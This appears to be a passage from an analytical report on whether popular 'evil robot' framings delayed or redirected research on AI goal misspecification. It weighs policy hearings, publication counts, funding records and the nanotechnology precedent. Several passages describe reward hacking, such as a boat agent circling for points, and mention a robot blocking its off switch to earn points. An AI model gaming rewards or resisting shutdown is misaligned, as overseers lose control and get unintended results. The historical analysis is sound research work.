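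Galanos's 2019 study, which traced the warnings of prestigious outsiders into government documents, helps explain why these politicians were discussing superintelligence. His term "expanding expertise" describes how a reputation in one field can give a person authority in another. Hawking was an expert on black holes and Musk on building companies, but officials treated their opinions about AI as worth answering.

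The American record fits this account. Obama named Musk, the White House report referred to influential industry leaders, and Cruz quoted Musk's remark about the demon. The computer scientists who complained to the White House about "celebrity non-experts" were right that famous people had politicians' attention.

The famous warnings got politicians' attention but had little influence over policy. Officials considered them and mostly decided that the danger was too distant to determine what the government should do. Technical researchers had more effect on the wording of the research plan, which followed their papers closely. The warnings plausibly helped bring about a workshop on safety and control, and so may have helped those researchers be heard. But the White House had other reasons to hold one. Self-driving cars and drones were already arriving, and experts at the workshops said that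 safety concerns were limiting the use of AI.

### Congress in 2025

Cruz chaired another Senate hearing on AI, titled "Winning the AI Race", on 8 May 2025. Much of it was about competition with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. When a senator asked whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI, Altman answered, "I don't think we need it."

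In 2023, Altman proposed to Congress an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could withdraw the licences of unsafe ones. In his 2025 appearance, he said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a comparison of the two appearances in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Popular images of robots had not changed much in those two years, so political priorities and OpenAI's commercial interests better explain the difference.

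By 2025, some legislators discussed very advanced AI without mentioning films. At a House hearing on 17 September 2025 (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025), the chairwoman, Nancy Mace, said in her opening statement that some experts expected artificial general intelligence "or the singularity" within a few years. Others thought it was decades away or impossible. She did not say what such a system might do wrong. Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, focused on job losses and fraud.

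Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, tried to convince legislators that superintelligence was a real prospect. He testified that every leading American AI company was explicitly trying to build it, and that the companies' leaders were "deadly serious" even though some people dismissed the idea as science fiction. He also cited evidence that was not available in 2016. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete software tasks that took human engineers an average of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the length of task that AI could manage was doubling every four to seven months.

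Hammond's first recommendation was that the government monitor the most advanced AI systems in real time, as a matter of national security. The White House had also asked for monitoring in 2016, when it thought machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

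## Was work on goal misspecification delayed?

In October 2016 the White House published a research plan that defined goal misspecification correctly, but very few researchers were working on the problem. Three years later, three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,701 papers between them, and only nine were about AI safety, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. The delay claim attributes part of this slow growth to the evil-robot and sentience framings. It needs four premises:

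1. The framings were prominent in what researchers and funders read.
2. Researchers and funders took the framings to be what safety researchers were claiming.
3. That mistake reduced the number of people, or the amount of money, working on goal misspecification.
4. Without the framings, and with everything else unchanged, the work would have begun earlier or grown faster.

Prominence is easy to grant, because most readers already knew the films even though few newspaper stories used either framing.

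There is mixed evidence that researchers confused the framings with the safety researchers' own argument. Some leading AI researchers already associated safety with science fiction in 2009, five years before Musk's remark about a demon. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes the summary of that year's AAAI panel, which was skeptical of "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel also said that some research on guiding autonomous systems would remind people of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

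The catalogue lists 35 objections to worrying about AI. About four are connected with the framings: that AI can't be conscious, that it has no body to hurt anyone with, that a malevolent machine would be no worse than malevolent people, and a general distrust of media coverage. Most of the others don't depend on the framings, including the objections that superintelligence is too far away and that people can build AI as a tool. The list doesn't show how often people raise each objection, but skeptics clearly had plenty of other reasons for doubt.

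Ariel Conn (2016) of the Future of Life Institute watched many hours of the White House workshops that summer and noticed how often researchers stood up to insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. Talk of the distant future may have embarrassed them, or they may have agreed with Ng that it was a poor use of time. We can't tell which from their insistence alone.

Even if the framings did drive some people away, they may not have delayed the work. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition already had far more applicants than awards, so if embarrassment had kept away another 50, the field might have lost some better proposals but few funded projects. By 2016 Karnofsky had money but could not find enough projects ready for it, so from then on each capable person who stayed away was a greater loss.

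The argument therefore depends mainly on what would have happened without the framings. Nobody can observe that, so the best available evidence is what researchers published and when.

### What publication counts show

Publication counts show when a subject grew, and citation counts show roughly how much people discussed it, but neither includes papers that people decided not to write.

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, call the drawbacks of measuring research by counting publications "massive". They collected research on the safety of AI powerful enough to transform society, and found that safety organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020. Across all organisations, the number fell only from 92 to 82, and blog posts rose from 125 to 161. They considered the pandemic, a move towards blogging and delays in finding new papers, but none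 of these fully explained the drop. Since they could not fully explain a fall of nearly a third in their own data, small changes in paper counts around 2014 are poor evidence of whether work on goal misspecification was delayed.

Several larger studies have counted AI safety research, using different methods. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for groups of papers that cite one another. Using keywords such as "value learning", "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback" and "corrigibility", they found 42 groups in which at least 5 percent of papers used a keyword and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to eight by reading titles and abstracts.

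*AI Safety for Everyone* searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential ones added 117. The reviewers kept the papers that gave a need for safe AI as a motive. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, trained a program to imitate its staff's judgement of which articles were about safety, and reported the results in *Still a drop in the bucket*. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019.

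| Study | What it counted | Papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Eight groups of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 15,197 | Substantial in the later 2010s |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Mostly peer-reviewed papers, up to November 2023 | 383 | Increasing since 2016 |
| ETO | Articles in English, 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | 312% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers at three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | From 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026 |

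The totals differ so much partly because ETO searched the whole literature and the last study searched three conferences. The two sources also define safety differently. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that its count includes bias, explainability and the testing of deployed systems as well as the specification of rewards. The conference study put fairness and general reliability in separate classes.

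None of the four gives a separate count for goal misspecification, and their labels can mislead. *AI Safety for Everyone* has a category called "system misspecification", but the most cited examples in it are about making a model forget some of its training data and retraining models quickly. Inverse reinforcement learning, which concerns goals, appears under "lack of control enforcement".

Even the make-up of the field in 2020 is uncertain. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 55.9 percent of safety papers that year were about understanding how models work, and 17.6 percent were about agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents would reason. But the conference study found that robustness to attack was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022. Such disagreements can easily arise with so few papers, as the percentages in *Whose Safety?* match 19 and 6 papers out of 34.

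The studies covering these years roughly agree on when the growth began. Juric and colleagues dated a significant increase to 2015 and named value alignment, which overlaps with goal misspecification, as the most important long-term topic. *AI Safety for Everyone* found growth from 2016 and assumes it was partly due to deep learning. Research was therefore increasing during or just after the headlines, so the open question is whether it would have grown faster without them.

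### Late citations and changing vocabulary

Papers and citations appear long after the decisions that lead to them. A researcher who read the open letter in January 2015 and applied for one of the institute's grants would have heard the result in July, started that autumn or the next year, and published in 2016 or 2017. Other researchers would then have needed time to read the paper and publish their own work, so many of the citations would have appeared in 2018 or later.

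If the headlines of late 2014 discouraged people from starting projects, the effect should appear in papers from about 2016 and in citations from about 2018. Flat citation counts in 2015 are therefore not evidence for or against such an effect.

The same delay makes recent research look less influential than older research. According to ETO's Research Almanac, safety articles from 2017 to 2022 averaged 45 citations each, while those from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28. The average fell largely because the later period leaves out some old articles, which had had years to collect citations, and adds many new ones, which had not. The average for all AI articles also fell, from 21 to 16.

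Citation totals for individual papers have a similar weakness. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and colleagues, had 3,661 citations when a blogger checked Google Scholar. This makes it one of the best-known papers in the field, but the total doesn't show whether interest began in 2016 or after ChatGPT.

Some earlier research on goal misspecification went by other names, so someone who searched only for "AI safety" would probably never find it. In 1998 two Danish researchers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. The boat in CoastRunners exploited a similar fault 18 years later. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can safely add rewards for progress if the system loses the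 same reward whenever it goes back. They called the subject "reward shaping".

Searchers still have this problem. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) partly studies citations to research on reward models, which are programs that learn from people's judgements how to score a system's output. Researchers settled on that name only recently, so the study also searched for general terms such as "policy", at the risk of counting too many papers. Toner and Acharya's keywords include "specification gaming" but not "reward hacking", which means nearly the same thing, although their method could still find papers on reward hacking through citations.

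Counts probably exaggerate how late work on goal misspecification began, because some of the apparent growth after 2015 consists of researchers adopting the word "safety" for problems they or their colleagues already studied. Their adoption of the word may suggest that it had become less embarrassing to use.

### A comparison with adversarial examples

Counting papers on one subject can't separate the effect of the framings from everything else that changed after 2014. A fair test needs a second subject that shared the other changes but attracted no robot stories. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system misread them, are an obvious candidate because newspapers had no reason to illustrate them with pictures of the Terminator. In a paper published in 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed a picture of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference,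 and a neural network then confidently labelled it an ostrich.

The test compares how fast the two subjects grew before and after the headlines began. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Papers per year (invented) | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | Growth to 2013 | Growth to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification | 40 | 60 | 120 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Adversarial examples | 10 | 20 | 80 | 2 times | 4 times |

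Research on goals was growing more slowly than the other subject even before the headlines, by 1.5 times while the other subject doubled. If its growth factor had stayed at three quarters of the other subject's, which quadrupled after 2013, it would have tripled to 180 papers, 60 more than it did reach. One might blame the framings for 120 missing papers only by assuming that research on goals would also have quadrupled, to 240.

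Now suppose that half of the 80 papers on adversarial examples in 2016 existed only because of one lucky discovery. Without it, that subject would only have doubled again, and research on goals should have grown 1.5 times, to 90. It reached 120, so the same invented records now suggest that the headlines helped. The answer depends heavily on why the comparison subject grew.

The publication records at first seem to suggest a delay. Toner and Acharya found three groups of papers on robustness, mostly about adversarial examples, totaling 6,154 papers. These groups had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017. The three groups on reward learning, which is close to what this report calls value learning, totaled 4,039 papers. They had more papers than the robustness groups in the early years and also grew substantially in the second half of the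 decade, but less rapidly.

However, research on adversarial examples did benefit from a lucky discovery. After 2014, anyone with an image classifier could reproduce the effect, invent a new attack or defeat someone else's defence. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, counted more than 150 papers in two years. Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the total at over 1,000 by August 2019, with more than one new paper a day. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's list of such papers had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. Few subjects in any science grow that fast, so a topic that grew more slowly was not necessarily held back.

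Biggio and Roli also dispute the starting date. Researchers had shown in 2004 that spammers could fool a spam filter by changing a few words in a message, and a leading conference held a workshop on such attacks in 2007. Biggio and Roli complain that people who worked on deep networks after 2014 kept rediscovering these earlier results. Toner and Acharya group papers by who cites whom, so they probably missed much of the older work. That would make the field look smaller at the start, and its later growth steeper, than they really were, which biases the comparison towards finding a delay in research on goals.

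The older history is more informative than the growth rates. Attacks on machine learning were a recognised subject for ten years before they became popular, and films about robots did not cause that delay. The subject became popular when people found that deep networks, which were then coming into wide use, were vulnerable too. Inverse reinforcement learning took a similar time to become popular after Russell and Ng defined it in 2000. A decade of modest interest seems fairly normal for a problem in systems that few people use.

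The reward-learning groups are also a poor measure of the research that the framings might have harmed. Most of the papers are about robots that learn tasks by watching people, and much of this work aims to make robots more responsive to their users. Researchers working on such robots in 2015 had little reason to care whether newspapers mocked Bostrom. Toner and Acharya say that reward learning fits awkwardly under "AI safety", and they were unsure how much of it to count. For one group of 1,352 papers, they estimate the relevant share as 81 percent in one place and 56 percent in another.

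If the framings discouraged people, they should have done the most damage to the research most closely tied to talk of superintelligence. Toner and Acharya found a group of such papers by chance. Its 1,268 papers include philosophical work on AI risk and some technical safety research, and its most cited publications include Bostrom's book and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The group grew steadily from 2010, and they mention no slump after 2014. However, only about 41 percent of the papers were relevant to safety, and others may have been written because the headlines made the subject fashionable.

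A better comparison would be with research on exploration in reinforcement learning, which is about how a system should try unfamiliar actions. It needs the same software and skills as research on reward hacking, so it would have benefited equally from better tools, and it attracted few media stories about robots. Someone would have to classify the papers by hand, using the vocabulary of each period. If research on goal misspecification fell behind research on exploration after 2014 but not before, that would be the first good statistical evidence of a delay.

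### Other explanations for the timing

Before deep reinforcement learning, researchers could show goal misspecification only in small or specialised systems. The simulated bicycle is a clear case, but nobody was afraid of that program. In December 2013 DeepMind published a program that learned Atari games from the screen image and the score, and in February 2015 it published a version that had learned 49 games. Researchers then had a general system that would learn to maximise whatever score they gave it, sometimes in ways they had not imagined.

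These dates limit how long the framings could have delayed the start of the work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared 16 months after the second Atari paper, and OpenAI's racing boat example followed six months later. Even counting from the first Atari program, only three years passed before the racing boat example. Planning, running and writing up research takes a good part of that time, so any delay in starting the deep learning version of the work was probably a matter of months.

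Theoretical work had no such obstacle. MIRI's staff could have written their mathematics in 1995. But theorists were scarce long before the headlines, so the framings of 2014 to 2016 can't explain most of the shortage.

Academic incentives were also weak because, as Karnofsky had concluded, no academic field was responsible for the problem. A graduate student who wanted to work on it would have had trouble finding a supervisor, a conference that would accept the paper, and a job afterwards. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped by restating the subject as experiments machine learning researchers could run.

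Some safety researchers accept part of the blame. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes their own community had made. The most common answers included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. The question was about the community's mistakes, so the experts had no reason to mention press coverage, and the sample included no one from MIRI, which several of them criticised. Still, the answers suggest that a researcher in 2014 could have fully understood the safety institutes and found them unappealing.

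Safety research also had very little money before Musk's gift. The conference study shows how much early work depended on a few sponsors. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list, compared with 150 of the 954 checkable papers in 2026. Across the whole period, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers and the Future of Life Institute in eight, though the study starts too late to include most of the work the 2015 awards paid for.

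These explanations are partly connected to the framings. A field can have few funders because it sounds silly, and a supervisor may discourage a student from entering it for the same reason. Karnofsky's long hesitation involved both ridicule and the silence of experts.

If alarming coverage held research back, the work should have grown fastest when coverage was calm. But newspapers used more language about danger after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the three conferences then accepted 101 safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. More than 90 percent of the safety papers in the study date from 2024 or later. The obvious cause is that millions of people were using chat models, and value learning had become commercially useful because training the models with people's feedback made the products better. *Whose Safety?* found that research on attacking and constraining models grew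 from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, while agent foundations, which doesn't need a working model, shrank to 0.6 percent.

The field may still have lost some people because of alarming coverage, even as it grew. Counts of papers would not show this loss, because they can rise much faster than the number of specialists. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025, while the number of conference papers rose from 48 to 744. Most of the extra papers came from researchers outside the dedicated organisations.

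The evidence fits a small delay better than a large one. Ridicule probably kept away some people the field could have used in 2016. But working systems, money and a problem statement that suited machine learning all arrived between 2013 and 2016, and the research followed within a year or two, which leaves little delay for the framings to explain.

### Nanotechnology and "grey goo"

People who fear that a lurid story can ruin a research programme often cite nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, and described a danger he called "grey goo", in which machines that copy themselves consume everything around them. The idea became famous, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, discussed it in a widely read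 *Wired* article in 2000. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a swarm of tiny killer machines.

By then the American government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, mostly on new materials, chemistry and electronics. Scientists who received this money had good reason to avoid being associated with Drexler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that assemblers could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to place single atoms. In a published exchange in 2003, he also told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

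Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research the same year. The House version had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject. The final law called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already worked on, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them.

AI researchers sometimes behaved similarly. Kambhampati, for example, wanted his colleagues to talk about benefits instead of safety. Drexler had also supplied the frightening image of "grey goo" himself, as Omohundro did with the sociopath and Musk did with the demon. Drexler later said he regretted the phrase.

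But even the nanotechnology case is weak evidence that a lurid story can hold back good research. Smalley thought assemblers were physically impossible, and nobody has built a general-purpose one since. Drexler's programme may have been so difficult that it would have stayed small even without the grey goo story. Goal misspecification was different because nobody could call it physically impossible after an AI agent had steered its boat in circles instead of finishing a race.

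The politics also differed. Nanotechnology researchers were protecting a large budget for a field that shared a name with Drexler's ideas. AI safety had no large budget in 2014, and much of the money that came later went to people who had warned about the risk, including Russell, MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Drexler had few defenders as eminent as Smalley, whereas Russell and the leaders of deep learning signed the same open letter. Congress dropped Drexler's subject from its research law, while the White House included value alignment in its research plan.

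## Was money or attention redirected to other subjects?

Congress wrote a study of molecular self-assembly into the law in place of a study of molecular manufacturing. If fear of "grey goo" was the reason, this was redirection in the strict sense, because a fixed amount of money or attention moved from one subject to another as a result of a framing.

Two other changes can look the same in the records. Imagine a funder that spends $6 million on goal misspecification and $4 million on autonomous weapons. Then newspapers fill with killer robots, and the funder's grants change in one of three ways:

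| Invented case | Labelled "goals" | Labelled "accidents" | Labelled "weapons" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the headlines | $6 million | none | $4 million | $10 million |
| Redirection | $4 million | none | $6 million | $10 million |
| Growth in both | $8 million | none | $12 million | $20 million |
| Relabelling | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | $10 million |

The share labelled "goals" falls from 60 to 40 percent in all three cases, but research on goals loses money only under redirection. Under growth in both, it gains $2 million, though it might have gained more if some of the new weapons money would have arrived anyway. Under relabelling, researchers do the same work but give a third of the goals research a different label.

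Donors in this field already consider what would have happened without a grant, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. If Alice had not received her grant, the money might have gone to Bob, or Alice might have studied something else. Anyone who claims that work on killer robots diverted money from goal misspecification therefore has to identify someone who would otherwise have received the money and spent it on that problem.

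### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots predates the headlines about superintelligence, though its name makes it the most obvious place to look for redirected money or attention. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched it in April 2013. That November, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, and their experts met in Geneva in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Human Rights Watch (2016) credits the campaign with spurring governments to act. It helped run the campaign, so it was not a neutral judge, but the sequence of events is consistent with its claim.

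The name probably helped the campaigners get noticed. But it doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from goal misspecification, because diplomats who negotiate arms treaties would not otherwise have spent those weeks on that problem.

AI researchers' attention is more likely than money to have been redirected. In July 2015, Stuart Russell presented the open letter on autonomous weapons at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists the team at DeepMind, Yann LeCun and Eric Horvitz among the signatories, and records that Russell discussed the letter on American public radio and Al Jazeera America. Russell was one of very few senior AI researchers working on value learning, and the letter took some of his time away from that work, though probably not much. The same newsletter reports that he sat on a Washington panel about AI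 risk with the head of MIRI, and he had just won the largest project grant in the institute's competition.

The letter also took up press attention. Kambhampati complained that it had dominated coverage of the conference, but he wanted reporters to write about the benefits of AI instead, which would not have brought much more attention to goal misspecification. Press interest in killer robots also did not last. Imbrie and colleagues found their Killer Robots frame in only 96 articles from 2020, or 0.2 percent of that year's AI coverage. The most common of their four frames that year was a race between countries or companies, followed by economic gain. Reporters who lost interest in killer robots did not clearly turn to goal misspecification.

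Money is easier to trace than attention, because the same pool funded Heather Roff's project on autonomous weapons and the awards for value learning. Her grant was $136,918. The Future of Life Institute's award page, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, describes two main products: a framework for deciding when people have meaningful control of a weapon, and a free dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons.

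Every project competed in principle for Musk's $6 million, but Open Philanthropy paid for the rest of the panel's strongest group, so Roff's $136,918 grant left no proposal on goals in that group unfunded. If nobody had proposed Roff's project, Open Philanthropy might have contributed less, or the panel might have funded projects further down its list. If those projects had resembled the winners, between 18 and 30 percent of the money, or roughly $25,000 to $41,000, would have gone to work on goals.

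The people involved also could not easily have switched to a subject such as inverse reinforcement learning. Roff's CV (2018) lists a book on Kant and the international responsibility to protect populations, and a fellowship at a US Air Force Academy centre. Her partner on the grant was Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons. Article 36 said in *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* that the results would feed into the Geneva talks.

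Their work partly overlapped with AI safety. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives a signal, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The second premise resembles the problem of scalable oversight, where a supervisor formally approves decisions she has no practical way to check. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control*, which introduces a later paper by Roff, adds that commanders would have serious difficulty predicting the effects of weapons that learn, and calls such weapons unacceptable.

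Roff's grant paid for a study of what soldiers and commanders do, though reporters had used it to illustrate a programme for saving the world from evil AI. Roff rejected the evil-robot framing. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, she said of an autonomous plane spontaneously going to war, "That's just not going to happen." She said people would always be the ones deciding to use these systems.

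### Explanation, fairness and robustness

The framings might also have helped research subjects that sounded more sensible than killer robots. A funder who wanted to do something about AI without appearing to believe in science-fiction scenarios could choose explainability or fairness, much as the White House preferred to focus on near-term risks.

DARPA began its programme on explainable AI on 10 August 2016 with a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The goal, as reproduced in HigherGov's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) gives one of DARPA's examples, an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm made a recommendation before investigating further.

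That is an ordinary military need, and it had become more pressing because deep learning systems worked well but were hard to interpret. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA artificial intelligence project aims to help humans and machines get along* (2016) reports that the programme would run for four years from May 2017. One part would build systems that explain themselves, and the other would apply psychological theories of explanation. DARPA was already funding Russell, so it could have spent some of this money on research into AI systems' goals. But its stated reasons for the programme make sense without reference to robots in films, and there is no sign that a programme on goals lost funding to this one.

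Explanation can also help with goal misspecification. If the tile robot could report that it covered the dirt because covering earns a point in a quarter of the time, its owner would immediately see what was wrong with the score, though she would still have to write a better one.

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund was much larger than anything in AI safety at the time except the pledges to OpenAI. According to its founding announcement, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the donors put up $27 million so that scholars in the humanities, social sciences and other fields could help shape AI. Farquhar's estimates of AI safety spending from 2014 through 2017, the last of which is a forecast, total about $22 million.

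Given who the donors were, this $27 million was unlikely to have gone to research on goal misspecification otherwise. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation, which is best known for supporting journalism, gave $5 million, and the investor James Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million each. The Omidyar Network's president said in a later announcement that the first round of grants focused on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, and that the work "must not only involve technologists". Robohub's *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* describes an emphasis on applied research and education.

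Hoffman is the only one of these donors who looks like a plausible source of money for research on goals, and he had already joined Musk and Altman in backing OpenAI in 2015. He funded both subjects, so this looks more like growth in both than redirection. He might have given OpenAI more if the ethics fund had not existed, but that would have been a choice between two causes he took seriously, and the killer-robot framing need not have influenced that choice.

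Donors had independent reasons to support the subjects the fund chose. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software for predicting which defendants would reoffend wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. This gave donors a documented harm to work on. In contrast, OpenAI's example of a game-playing boat that went in circles had been public for less than a month when the fund opened.

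Robustness received more than a fifth of the money in the 2015 competition, which made it the largest direct competitor of research on goals. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be premature to feel confident about which directions would matter, so it hoped for a range of approaches. It named robustness to new contexts, transparency, calibrated uncertainty and forecasting as especially promising, "though with low confidence", and thought that early work on learning human values might be useful later. This technical judgement about what to try first probably led some money that could have gone to research on goals to go to robustness instead, but the framings played no part in it.

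### New names for the same problems

Researchers could also avoid an embarrassing subject by renaming it. The January 2015 letter used the phrase "robust and beneficial", which was milder than "superintelligence" but still covered goal misspecification. Researchers who would never have signed a letter about superintelligence could sign this one. The Future of Life Institute used the phrase again for the grant competition, which Open Philanthropy thought was the first to explicitly offer money to mainstream academics for this kind of work.

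The new name also confused some applicants, who told Open Philanthropy that they couldn't tell which research was eligible. Almost any worthwhile project makes AI more robust or more beneficial, so research on economics, weapons and software verification could compete for money that a narrower name would have reserved for research on objectives. But a grant program called "controlling superintelligence" would have had fewer applicants, and Hinton and LeCun might not have signed the letter that encouraged Musk to fund the grants.

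The word "accidents", which Amodei and colleagues chose in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had a similar effect. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect three of that paper's terms to older arguments about superintelligence. They link negative side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that uses up everything else to make paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. The links are plausible, but Roytburg and Miller cover them in only one sentence, and the idea of reward hacking also comes from engineering examples unrelated to Yudkowsky, such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

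The new vocabulary let machine learning researchers work on these problems without first taking a position on human extinction. "Accident" suits a robot that knocks over a vase, but it is an odd word for a robot that blocks its off switch because doing so earns more points. Shutdown avoidance is not among the paper's five problems, but work on it went ahead elsewhere under the equally mild name "interruptibility", so the omission doesn't seem to have deprived it of money or attention.

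Renaming continued after 2016, which makes the later records hard to interpret. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history built on a table of 323 events, lists its last event for "reward modelling" in 2017. But the work continued as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), the standard way to train chat models on people's judgements. The number of papers found under that name rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Anyone who followed only the old term would conclude that the research had stopped and its money had gone elsewhere.

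In this case, more than the name changed. Commercial use brought far more engineers to RLHF than safety grants could have paid for. It also changed what counted as success, since a company can be satisfied with a model that its customers rate highly, while a safety researcher has to ask whether high ratings are a good proxy for what people want.

The word "safety" has since become less popular. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute replaced it with "Security", and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic of the movement accuses campaigners of replacing "human extinction" with "national security" to promote the same policies. The article is hostile and gives little evidence of intent, but it is right that people who notice the relabelling may trust the speaker less.

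### Did talk of extinction take money from present harms?

Critics of AI safety make the opposite charge, that the field, with its talk of human extinction, took money and attention from people whom AI was already harming. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* in October 2016 that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. *Nature* repeated the complaint in a 2023 editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

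This charge is aimed at the researchers' own argument as much as at the film version of it. Roytburg and Miller call it the "distraction argument". According to this argument, talent, funding and attention are limited, and extinction is so large a danger that even a small chance of it can outweigh any number of wrongful arrests or unfair job rejections, so justice for the people affected has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative risk. The mechanism is plausible. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books like Bostrom's contain wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk.

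*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "safety" came to cover only catastrophes from future systems. Work on present harms would then count as safety only if it also reduced the risk of catastrophe, and experts on those harms would lose their place in political discussions of safety. A government with a budget for "AI safety" could then move money between subjects without deciding to.

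In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how the field gained its influence. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that these had created a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They think large donations helped it spread, especially the FTX Future Fund's in 2022, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn about "monoculture", the danger that a close-knit group will stop noticing its own mistakes.

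Shazeda Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, that the AI safety community was not that big when her team began its research in 2022 but was "very well funded" by philanthropies and individual technology billionaires. She pointed out that other people had worked for years on biased hiring software and mistaken arrests before any group called itself "AI safety".

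This is good evidence that a few donors gave one set of ideas unusual reach, but weaker evidence that work on present harms lost money, because the donors were already committed to those ideas. Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy chose AI safety as part of a broader concern with threats to humanity's future. If they had not funded AI safety, they would more likely have given to work on pandemics than to work on biased hiring.

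The case for redirection is stronger for public money. Ahmed mentioned a $20 million programme for safety research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The NSF's own contribution came from a limited budget, so some other research must have received less money. That could have been research on fairness or almost anything else in computer science.

Research on present harms has meanwhile grown. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers on safety and 2,959 on ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, with another 609 that combined the two. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one of the two fields, which suggests that few researchers moved from studying bias to studying extinction risk. The fields may be less separate than that figure implies, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords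 from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the dispute as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but they also found that both sides worked on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so a grant for any of these could be counted as funding for either side.

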